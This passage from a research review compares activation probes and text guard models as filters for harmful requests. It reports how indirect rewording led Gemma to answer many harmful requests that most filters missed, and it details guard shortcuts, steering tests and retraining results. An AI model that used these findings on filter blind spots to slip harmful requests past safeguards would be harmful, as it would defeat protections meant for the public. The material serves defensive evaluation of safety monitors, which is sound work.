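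The models also retained some information about objects they couldn't name. Phi-3-mini, for instance, could pick the right description out of four for 39 objects it failed to name. The study paired such objects with similar ones that the model had named. Copying the whole description's activations gave gains 1.5 to 2.5 nats smaller for the unnamed objects, but the similarity scores of the two groups were not significantly different. A further test checked whether a description and its paraphrase produced matching activations. The unnamed objects did about as well as the named ones in Phi-3-mini and worse in SmolLM2, though the difference in SmolLM2 did not persist under further checks.

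The task was easier than screening requests would be. The prompt asked for the name and gave three worked examples, whereas someone asking for help with a described object usually wants something other than its name. Language-model agents wrote the descriptions, which may be tidier than what people type. All three models are tiny by current standards, and Cárdenas Piepereit does not assume that the results carry over to other models.

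### From a readable name to a working filter

Finding a name in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. A trained probe may detect information that the model ignores, or the probe may itself derive the name from other information in the activations. For example, a probe trained to recognise Paris could learn to respond to traces of the words "Eiffel" and "Tower", much as a word-frequency classifier would. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, therefore calls for causal interventions, in which researchers change a representation and see what happens to the answer. The swaps in Claude and the replaced activations in Yao and colleagues' models are interventions of this kind.

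A model can also identify something and then fail to use it. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes components that carry an already identified bridge entity to the point where the model answers. The model's success at the same question in different languages depends on whether these components contribute strongly enough. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes some failures to the upper layers, which had specialised in converting representations from one form to another instead of reasoning with them.

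A filter that reads activations could exploit a name represented there even if the model doesn't use it, but the model's use of the name makes the signal dependable. If a model cannot give specific help without representing the substance, a successful harmful request should produce something a probe can detect, but if the model can reach the answer by association alone, the request may succeed without producing a clear signal. In either case, a probe that has only learned to recognise telltale words has no advantage over a text filter.

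The signal would also have to be strong enough to keep false alarms rare. In Yang and colleagues' best result, a question describing the right entity scored higher than its near copy 78% of the time, which is roughly comparable to an AUROC of 0.78. If the scores for descriptions and near copies formed bell curves of equal width, a filter with that AUROC and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch only about 11% of the descriptions. A trained probe should do better than a score based on one token, and ordinary requests should be easier than near copies to distinguish from descriptions of a hazard. But real traffic is harder in one way than the ranking test in "Before the Word", where one of the eleven names was always correct, because most real requests involve none of the hazards a filter looks for.

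Results from Claude are more promising on this point. A concept almost never topped the Jacobian lens readings when the prompt neither mentioned it nor asked the model to think about it. But those prompts were simple copying tasks, and a chemistry student's innocent question might lead the model to represent a dangerous substance.

These experiments also used ordinary subjects, such as Stevie Wonder. A model may know less about an obscure toxin. Developers also train models to treat dangerous topics differently, which could make the representation clearer or harder to find. Even a clear representation of a substance would help only if a general harm probe, or a classifier built on concept features, responded to it correctly.

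If the model can't work out what a description refers to, a probe has no referent to find. This failure also gives some protection, because a model that doesn't know which substance the user means is less able to give specific help. But the description may contain enough detail for the model to help without identifying the substance. A model may also fail to identify the substance until it writes out its reasoning, which made a large difference in the tests that excluded shortcuts. A probe that reads only the request would then miss the reference, but one that also reads the reply could still catch it, as could a text filter if the model writes the name.

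## Tests that state the same harmful aim bluntly, directly and indirectly

The closest published comparison of text filters and probes varies how openly a request states its aim, rather than replacing names with descriptions. Karne gave the same harmful requests, in blunt, direct and indirect wording, to four text filters, two probes and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with average activations for harmful and harmless requests. These last three monitor the model's internal activations. On indirect requests that the protected model was willing to answer, the two best text filters caught about twice as many as any of the three internal monitors, but the worst text filter caught almost none.

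### What each test changes

In Karne's study, a blunt request states its aim without softening it, a direct one states it plainly and an indirect one implies it. The levels differ in how openly a request expresses its aim, so even an indirect request may still name its hazard. The rewriting instructions required each version to keep any target, quantity or method that the original specified. Some rewrites may still have replaced a hazard's name with a description, but the study does not report results for those separately.

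The filters also saw only the requests, so the results do not show what a filter that reads replies would have caught.

Karne and Balaji applied the same three levels to instructions for kitchen robots, and Mishra and colleagues reworded requests to 15 models. Two other studies are less comparable. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's activations while the model generates its reply, and tests it on "implicit" harm. One of its test sets, DiaSafety, comes from *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) and consists of about 11,000 pairs of a message and a reply. Every unsafe reply in DiaSafety is unsafe only in context, as when a chatbot answers "I think so" to a prejudiced claim. The harm is in the reply, and the user may have no harmful aim.

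*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten text guards on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts. Because the new prompts are not rewrites of the public ones, the two sets differ in subject as well as wording.

| Test | What changes | What the filters read | Filters compared | Equal false-positive rates? |
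|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | How openly the same request states its aim | Request | Text guards, probes, Latent Guard | Yes, 1% of general chat |
| Karne and Balaji | How openly the reason for a fixed task reveals harm | Instruction | Text guards, probes | Only roughly, because few harmless instructions set the probes' thresholds |
| Mishra and colleagues | Surface wording and persuasive framing | Request | Probes, Latent Guard, text classifiers, one text guard | Yes, matched to the model's own refusals of harmless prompts |
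| *AERIC* | Whether a reply is safe in its context | Prompt and reply | One internal monitor, three text guards | No thresholds in the main test, unequal ones in the second |
| Young | Public prompts or new ones | Request | Text guards only | No |

### How Karne prepared the requests

Karne began with 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. It kept each original unchanged as the blunt, direct or indirect version, whichever fitted its wording, and a language model, normally Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then scored how explicit each version was on a ten-point scale and checked that all three were requests for the same thing. Scores averaged 3.3 for indirect wording, 6.2 for direct and 9.1 for blunt.

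The final set has 647 requests. Karne dropped 67 others, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to rephrase. Most of those 29 concerned biology, so the test provides little evidence about how well filters work on one of the subjects where developers most want them to work.

Two people checked 100 of the sets without knowing which version was which. They judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%, mostly because they ranked some direct versions above the blunt ones. They could thus distinguish indirect versions from the other two much more reliably than direct from blunt. The typical indirect version was also longer, at 46 tokens, compared with 20 for direct and 32 for blunt.

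The protected model was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight replies to each version of a request and counted it as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in at least one of the other two wordings. These 344 matter most for judging a filter, because the model's own refusals fail to stop them when they are reworded.

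Karne had two automatic graders compare the answers with what the original requests had asked for, to check whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). The two human annotators were stricter, and judged that nearly all of the 200 answers they read gave what the original request had asked for. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered even more of the indirect requests, 482 of 647.

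### Text guards and internal monitors at the same false-positive rate

All seven filters used thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless WildChat prompts. The table covers indirect wording, except for the last column, which counts a miss whenever the filter passed a softened version and the model answered it.

| Filter | AUROC | Recall on the 307 requests the model refused | Recall on the 340 it answered | Misses among the 344 whose answer depended on wording |
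|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 245 |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 261 |

The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Four other probes, which read different tokens or layers, did no better, with recall of 0.07 to 0.22 on answered requests. The weakest averaged its score over every token of the request, which may have diluted the signal in the longer indirect versions.

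The activation probes caught more of the refused requests than any text guard did, but catching requests that were refused anyway adds little protection. On the answered requests, the probes were close to Qwen3Guard, well ahead of Llama Guard 3 and well behind the other two text guards. The text guards differed from one another far more than the average text guard differed from the average probe. Part of gpt-oss-safeguard's advantage may come from its size and the computation it uses, since it has 120 billion parameters and reasons over a written policy before giving a verdict, while a probe computes a single weighted sum.

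The filters also differed in their training data. Karne used the text guards as their developers released them, but fitted the probes to just 3,000 prompts and built Latent Guard from 200. The results therefore compare particular filters and can't show whether activations contain more or less useful information than text.

Mishra and colleagues compared text classifiers and probes more directly by training them on the same examples. With 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, a linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81 on reworded requests, and a classifier that used a separate model's summary of the text's meaning reached 0.79. With both filters set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, the probe caught 31.5% of the harmful requests and the text classifier caught 32.7%. Latent Guard, given the same examples, reached an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.75 of a TF-IDF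 classifier.

The ranking in Karne's table also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the thresholds. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Karne reset them to flag 1% of that collection, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard 270 and Latent Guard 283. The two probes and the other two text guards each missed between 326 and 330. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard still missed the fewest, but their lead was much smaller, and Latent Guard moved ahead of Qwen3Guard. A developer choosing between these filters would have to test them on their own traffic.

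### Why AUROC stays high while recall falls

Both probes had a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard, but gpt-oss-safeguard caught more than twice as many of the answered requests. On average, an indirect request scored higher on the linear probe than 91% of harmless prompts, but it had to score higher than 99% to cross the threshold.

AUROC also pools requests the model refuses with those it answers, which hides the difference in detection rates between the two groups. The linear probe caught 67% of the refused indirect requests and 21% of the answered ones.

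A looser threshold flags more of the high-ranking requests. When each filter flagged 10% of harmless prompts, the attention probe's misses fell from 259 to 93. Qwen3Guard missed 85, WildGuard missed 39, and Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Refusing one harmless request in ten would be unacceptable in a general chatbot, but a developer might accept that rate of flagging from the first filter in a cascade if the second filter could recognise the implied aim.

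### What combining filters achieved

Two filters can catch more requests together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. Karne tested all 21 pairs, flagging a request if either filter flagged it. With unchanged thresholds, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 requests when Karne loosened its threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts.

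If a pair may flag only 1% of harmless prompts in total, both filters need stricter thresholds. Under that limit, the best pair missed 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone, and all seven filters together missed 184. When two filters' rankings were averaged, only one pair did better than the best single filter. That pair was again WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, and it missed 133 requests.

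Karne attributes these results to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. The explanation fits less well for the pairs of most interest here, which combine gpt-oss-safeguard with an internal monitor. These pairs missed between 190 and 218 requests, almost exactly the number expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The two detectors did miss partly different requests, but the stricter thresholds caused more misses than the pairing prevented.

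### The same three levels in instructions to robots

Karne and Balaji controlled the wording more tightly. They paired five kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, with 51 reasons that would make the task harmful. Only the reason changed between levels of directness, and each set included a harmless reason of similar length. The robot model π0.5 completed the task in 95–97% of runs whatever the reason, so any protection had to come from a filter.

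| Share flagged as harmful | Harmless reason | Implied harm | Harm stated as fact | Blunt harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text guards | 0% | 0–6% | 0–33% | 92–98% |
| Linear probe on the robot model | 2% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| Human annotators | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

People recognised the intent in 82% of the implied cases, while the best text guard flagged 6%. This is evidence against the objection that implied harm is too ambiguous for a filter to flag. Part of that gap came from setting the guards' thresholds on ordinary chat. After Karne and Balaji reset them using 71 harmless robot instructions, WildGuard flagged 33% of the implied cases, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% and Qwen3Guard 4%. These figures are rough because each threshold depended on a single false alarm among the 71 instructions.

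The probe caught slightly more implied harm than the text guards did at their original thresholds, but it missed most of the bluntly stated harm. Training a language model to control a robot seems to have made harm harder to detect from its activations. Probes on the language models before that training ranked harmful instructions above harmless ones almost perfectly. The probe on Llama 2 flagged every blunt instruction but only 6% of the implied ones.

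Even near-perfect ranking is weak evidence that those probes recognised intent, because a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.97 on implied harm. Its score shows that the harmful and harmless reasons used different vocabulary. At its threshold, the classifier flagged 57% of the implied cases. Karne and Balaji had trained it on the same kind of instructions, an advantage the text guards lacked.

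### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Karne looked inside both Gemma and Qwen3Guard for the cause of the misses. In Gemma, Karne gave each request a harm reading, which is its position along a difference-of-means direction for harm, in standard deviations of the readings for harmless prompts. Indirect requests that the model refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard's threshold corresponds to about 2.1, between the two averages, which is why it missed most of the answered requests. Across the 344 requests, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 from the blunt version to the version the model answered, although both versions asked for the same thing.

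A similar reading inside Qwen3Guard also fell as the wording softened. To find out whether wording could change the guard's verdict by itself, Karne ran a steering test, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations and leaves the text alone. The change was

h′ = h + α · s · e

where h is the activation vector, e is the average direction from a request's indirect version to its blunt one, s is the average size of that shift and α sets the strength. At α = 1, the activations move as far as they typically do when a request goes from indirect to blunt. Karne calculated the direction from half of the requests and applied it to indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. The table shows how many of these Qwen3Guard then flagged.

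| Strength α | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm direction removed | Explicitness direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Karne had 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels and calculated the direction from those alone. This direction still raised the share of flagged requests from 26% to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat bluntness as evidence of harm, separately from what the request is about.

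The experiment covers one guard and one way of finding directions. Karne notes that removing a single harm direction may leave other information about harm in place. The test steered only harmful requests, so it does not show how often an equally blunt but harmless request would cross the threshold. Karne did not steer a probe, so the evidence that internal monitors share the weakness comes from their falling scores.

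### Retraining a guard to look past the wording

If a guard has learned to rely on bluntness, training it on examples that separate bluntness from harm should correct this. Karne split the 647 requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, and trained Qwen3Guard further on several mixtures of examples. After each run, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of WildChat prompts.

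In the study's main result, recall on answered indirect requests rose from 0.24 to 0.89, but one version of the guard reached 0.98. Karne trained both versions on harmful requests at all three levels. The scores differ because the version that reached 0.98 was trained on harmless prompts only in their ordinary wording, while the other was trained on harmless prompts at all three levels.

| Added training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives, harmless requests in indirect wording | False positives, harmless requests with alarming words | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
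|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful rewrites, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

The version with 98% recall had learned a new shortcut, treating indirect wording as a sign of harm, because its training data contained such wording only in harmful requests. At a threshold that still flagged only about 1% of general chat, it flagged 16% of harmless requests that were phrased indirectly. Adding the harmless rewrites to the training data removed nearly all of those false alarms but lowered recall by nine percentage points.

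The guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process. The usual remedy is to train on hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of these from OR-Bench, a collection for finding filters and models that refuse too much. When the training set also included the harmful and harmless rewrites, recall on the indirect requests stayed at 91%, and false alarms on alarming words barely changed. But average recall on the 24 other test sets fell back to its starting level of 44%, and recall on harmful requests that use persuasive arguments fell from 36% to under 4%.

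Without the rewrites, the hard negatives reduced recall on answered indirect requests much further, to 4%. Karne attributes this to the OR-Bench prompts, which tend to be indirect and close to a harmful subject but are all labelled "safe". The guard learned to classify requests in that style as safe, regardless of their content.

Karne added 450 harmless questions with alarming words, each written at all three levels of explicitness, and penalised the guard for changing its original verdicts on harmless text. False alarms on alarming words fell to 4.8%, with recall at 88% on indirect requests. Recall on persuasive requests was 23%, down from 36% without these additions but still well above the original guard's 8%. The main steps had similar but larger effects on Llama Guard 3. The harmful rewrites raised its recall from 5% to 99% but also made it flag 38% of harmless indirect requests. Adding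 harmless rewrites reduced recall to 91% and false alarms to 1.3%.

Karne concludes that any style of wording that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut. By the same reasoning, a guard trained on harmful requests that describe a substance without naming it, but not on harmless requests that do the same, might start to flag descriptions in general.

Karne retrained only text guards, so the study can't show whether a probe would gain as much from the same examples. Mishra and colleagues give some reason to expect a gain. A probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class overcame the loss in ranking caused by persuasive framing, while text classifiers trained on the same examples did not. On framed requests, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a comparable text classifier's, with a clear advantage in all 15 models. The probe had no other clear advantage on these reworded requests,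 and this one disappeared in the overall results.

### Guards on prompts they have not met before

Young reports that text guards were less accurate on new prompts than on public ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. The abstract and results table both give 33.8%, but two illustrations in the paper give 24%. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones.

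The two sets differ in too many ways for the drop to measure that effect. About 500 of the public prompts are ordinary conversations that a guard should let through, while all but 10 of the new prompts are labeled "refuse". Young wrote the new prompts to get past guards by placing requests in professional settings, and some read like legitimate questions. One asks how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Letting this question through counts as an error, though many people would consider it the correct decision.

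Karne's paired requests provide firmer evidence of the same weakness. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the requests when they were worded bluntly and 40% when the same requests were worded indirectly.

### Watching the activations while the model replies

The monitor in *AERIC* has access to something that Karne's probes lacked: the model's activations during its reply. For each new token it computes

g = f − αc + βr

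Here f estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, within the next 16 tokens. The second score, c, measures signs that the reply is supportive or cautious, so that an emotional conversation doesn't raise an alarm merely for being emotional. The third, r, measures how far the activations have moved from those for the prompt, in the direction that separated unsafe from safe replies to the same prompts in training. The weights α and β are positive constants. To prevent one odd token from triggering an alarm, the monitor smooths the result:

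m(t) = 0.3 g(t) + 0.7 m(t−1)

The three scores use only 387 trained parameters. The harmful replies used for training came mostly from data on explicit harm, so the tests on implicit harm show whether the training carries over.

The main tests used 1,094 exchanges from DiaSafety and 550 from Harmful Advice, a set of safe and unsafe personal advice. The monitor read activations from one of two small models, Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. The strongest alternative was a version of Qwen3Guard that labels a reply token by token.

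| AUROC | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Monitor on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 |

The monitor ranked replies slightly better than the streaming guard, but the 95% intervals overlap. On DiaSafety, the intervals run from 0.684 to 0.743 for the monitor on Qwen3-8B and from 0.651 to 0.713 for the guard. These scores come from the end of each reply, so they do not measure how early the monitor could raise an alarm.

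Training data may explain part of the small lead. With f alone, the monitor on Qwen3-8B scored 0.684 on DiaSafety, level with the guard, and only 0.687 on Harmful Advice. Adding c, which was trained partly on safe text from sources of advice, raised the Harmful Advice score to 0.843. The improvement may therefore come as much from training on advice text as from anything special about activations.

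A second test favours the monitor much more but is harder to interpret. Two models received harmful requests and were told to answer without refusing. Within the first 64 tokens of Qwen3-8B's replies to 320 HarmBench requests, the monitor raised an alarm in 64% of cases and three text guards did so in 11–22%. With the Gemma model, the rates were 47% for the monitor and 21–38% for the guards. However, the monitor's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe replies in a separate calibration set, while the guards used their standard verdicts. The test did not measure the guards' false alarms, so a looser threshold could explain some or all of the difference. The test also used requests that state their aims openly.

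The monitor's advantage in speed is much clearer. On 63 requests, it increased the average time to generate a reply by 2.3%, while the streaming guard increased it by 79%. Running WildGuard again after every eight tokens more than tripled it.

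## What probes learn: the hazard, the wording or the model's plan to refuse

The internal monitors in Karne's tests caught a smaller share of harmful requests when the requests implied their aim instead of stating it, so the monitors' scores must depend partly on something other than the harm a request could do. A probe may respond to the hazard itself, to wording that often accompanies hazards, or to signs that the model is about to refuse.

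### A bioweapons classifier built from concept features

Concept features look promising for this problem because each one should respond to a subject however the user words it. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, tests them in a filter for prompts about biological weapons. It describes two kinds of linear classifier trained on synthetic prompts labelled harmful or harmless. One kind took raw activations from the model's middle layer, as an ordinary probe does, and the other took the strength of each concept feature in that layer. The researchers included extra biology text in the dictionary learning data to get more detailed biological features.

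The tests used further synthetic sets and one set of prompts written by people. On the synthetic sets, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, as long as the classifier used each feature's highest value across the prompt. On the human set, reading only the last token worked better, and raw activations did slightly better than features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Reading the whole prompt gives a classifier about 100 times as many active features, so it may have learned quirks of the synthetic data.

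The features outperformed raw activations most clearly when the text changed form. The researchers translated one synthetic set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and converted some of it into a computer encoding. The feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. When a question about the long-term effects of pneumonia used abbreviated spelling, the raw-activation classifier changed its label, while the feature classifier correctly labelled the question harmless. A translated prompt still names the hazard, so the AUROC result is weak evidence about prompts that replace the name with a description.

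Researchers can also inspect features to see what a classifier has learned. Here, one feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to formatting requirements and had nothing to do with biology. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. A further test confirmed that both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier relied heavily on formatting requirements. Concept features made this irrelevant pattern easier to find but did not stop the classifier from learning it.

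Dictionary learning always leaves part of the activations unexplained. Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on this part, and it did about as well as the others. They suspect that traces of each feature remain there but did not investigate, so the good results may not depend on isolating concepts. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline, which developers might prefer when performance matters more than interpretability.

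### High accuracy on familiar data, large losses on new data

A year later, Wang and colleagues argued that probes for harmful prompts mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained each probe on the last layer's activations at the last token to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones. When the test prompts came from the same two collections, accuracy exceeded 98%.

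The probes were then tested on collections not used in training. The table shows the range of results across seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Harmful prompts used in training | Accuracy on familiar collections | Harmless Dolly prompts passed | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged |
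|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes missed most of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, all of which are harmful. Probes on larger models did not do consistently better.

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words or short sequences of words and combine the evidence from each. On familiar data, these classifiers nearly matched the probes, with accuracies of 84–100%, mostly above 95%. The harmful and harmless collections must therefore differ a great deal in vocabulary, though this alone doesn't prove that a probe relies on the same differences.

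A test with altered prompts gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length, so instructions for making a weapon might become instructions for making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless sentences. After GPT-4o reworded them to break the pattern of the harmful prompts, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts containing alarming words with similar harmful ones.

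These probes evidently gave a lot of weight to grammar and trigger words, and had not learned to use the models' own ability to judge harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models did better, classifying 96.5–100% correctly in each of four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench.

### How much of the failure comes from training

The choice of training examples may explain much of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. Nothing in the training data discouraged a probe from relying partly on this difference, and a probe that did so would do well on familiar data but let through much of AdvBench. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes let most of its prompts through.

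Training on more varied data probably helps considerably. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 collections with 105,000 prompts, then trained each probe on 17 collections and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes flagged 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' two probes on the same model flagged 15.2% and 41.7% of AdvBench, and 7.5% and 29.0% of HarmBench. The two studies used different classifiers, but both read the last layer, so the wider range of training data is a likely reason for Fomin's higher rates.

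The probe still did worse on prompts from new collections. Its AUROC on Llama was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when they did not. Across four models, the loss ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Fomin could identify a prompt's collection from the activations alone with 89% accuracy. Many collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source often reveals the label. None of seven standard methods for reducing a classifier's dependence on its sources eliminated the loss. One removed the directions that best identified the source, and accuracy on new collections fell by 1.75 percentage points. Information about a prompt's source and its harmfulness therefore seems to overlap in the activations.

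Concept features did not reliably avoid the problem. On Llama, a classifier built on them reached an AUROC of only 0.838 on new collections, but on Gemma-3-27B, they did better than raw activations, with 76% accuracy compared with 68%. Fomin checked the 50 most influential features in each classifier. When one collection was left out of training, 28% of them in Llama and 44% in Gemma lost at least half their weight or reversed their effect. Removing these features from the Llama classifier barely changed its AUROC, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

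Fomin's comparison of the probe with text filters gave mixed results. With a stricter threshold, the probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, close to Llama Guard's 3.0%. It caught 60% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, while Llama Guard caught 29%. On openly harmful requests, the probe caught only 65% and Llama Guard caught 97%. Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge each prompt. This matched the probe's 60% on jailbreaks and caught 86% of openly harmful requests, while flagging 4.4% of harmless prompts.

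Wang and colleagues' choice of the last layer probably matters less. They also trained probes on the first and middle layers of three models. The middle-layer probes flagged 32–46% of AdvBench and the last-layer probes flagged 34–43%, so neither was consistently better.

However, the best layer may depend on what the probe must distinguish. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Layer 13 was best for telling AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, while layer 23 was best for XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts look alike. They suggest that judging meaning takes more computation than spotting a surface cue.

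At that layer the probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on English XSTest prompts it had not trained on. This shows that a probe can learn to separate prompts that look alike. However, several XSTest prompts often share the same alarming word, so the test prompts may have closely resembled the training ones. Balani and Panda also describe the data inconsistently, at one point calling the harmful half safe. When they applied the English probe to machine translations, its AUROC on XSTest fell to 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. On the easier comparison between AdvBench and Alpaca, it stayed at 0.98 or above in all three languages, so that test alone would have missed the drop.

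Adding harmless examples to the training data can correct a shortcut. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads. For many of the attacks in the classifier's training data, the researchers added a harmless twin with the same material but no hidden instruction. False alarms on such twins fell from 59% to 17% in one test setting and from 39% to 6% in another. In the second setting, however, recall on unformatted injections also fell, from 89% to 58%.

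Better examples may not be enough if the label depends on combining two pieces of information. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports tests of whether detectors can tell when a situation breaks a particular rule, using a test set in which they had to consider the rule and the situation together. Low-compute detectors, including probes and guard models, did little better than chance. Even probes trained on this kind of data reached an AUROC of at most 0.67. An indirect reference can pose a similar difficulty, because its words may all seem harmless without a fact that connects them.

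A fixed threshold may account for some of the remaining losses. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so a probe that ranked every AdvBench prompt above every harmless one would still appear to fail if all the scores fell below its threshold. A probe could also score the sentences about bread lower than the harmful originals and still flag both. AUROC measures ranking without a fixed threshold, so it would help distinguish poor ranking from a badly placed threshold. Fomin's results suggest that both problems occur, because ranking got worse on new collections and the best threshold varied widely among them.

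### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

If a probe can detect the model's judgment of harm, it might catch a request that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues offered evidence for this in 2025 by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token before the model's reply.

Researchers averaged a model's activations for harmful instructions it refused and, separately, for harmless ones it answered. They then compared these averages with the activations for instructions the model handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model answered tended to lie near the other harmful ones. Just before the reply, they lay closer to the instructions the model answered. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations seemed to reflect harmfulness at the end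 of the instruction and the model's coming decision just before the reply.

A steering test supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. The researchers added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Moving the activations for a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

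A reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's effect, which is to make words typical of refusals more likely. They left open whether the model also represents a decision to decline. They also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a general harm direction might work better for some hazards than for others.

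Latent Guard reads the token at the end of the instruction. In the original tests, it recognised 75% of the persuasive prompts that had led Qwen2 to comply, while Llama Guard 3 recognised 17.8%. The harm signal also barely changed after the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions. Both results suggest that the monitor would keep working when the model fails to refuse.

### Separating a judgment from a plan to refuse

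Mishra and colleagues tested whether such monitors really work independently of refusals. They compared 38 internal monitors, which combined several methods with different training sets and the two token positions. In slightly simplified notation, they treat a monitor's score for request x as

s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + noise

where J is a judgment of the request and P is the model's plan, meaning its tendency to refuse. The weights a and b say how much each contributes. If P dominates, the score falls whenever clever wording makes the model more willing to answer, and it rises when the model is about to refuse something harmless. Such a monitor can't catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. If a model helps because it doesn't treat a described substance as dangerous, a monitor of its plan will stay silent too.

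Detection accuracy does not reveal which part dominates, because models refuse most openly harmful requests, so judgment and plan usually agree. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at prompts on which two models, A and B, behaved differently. Let π(A) be the probability that A's monitor scores a random prompt that only A refused above a random prompt that only B refused. Let π(B) be the same with the models swapped. The disagreement statistic is

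Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

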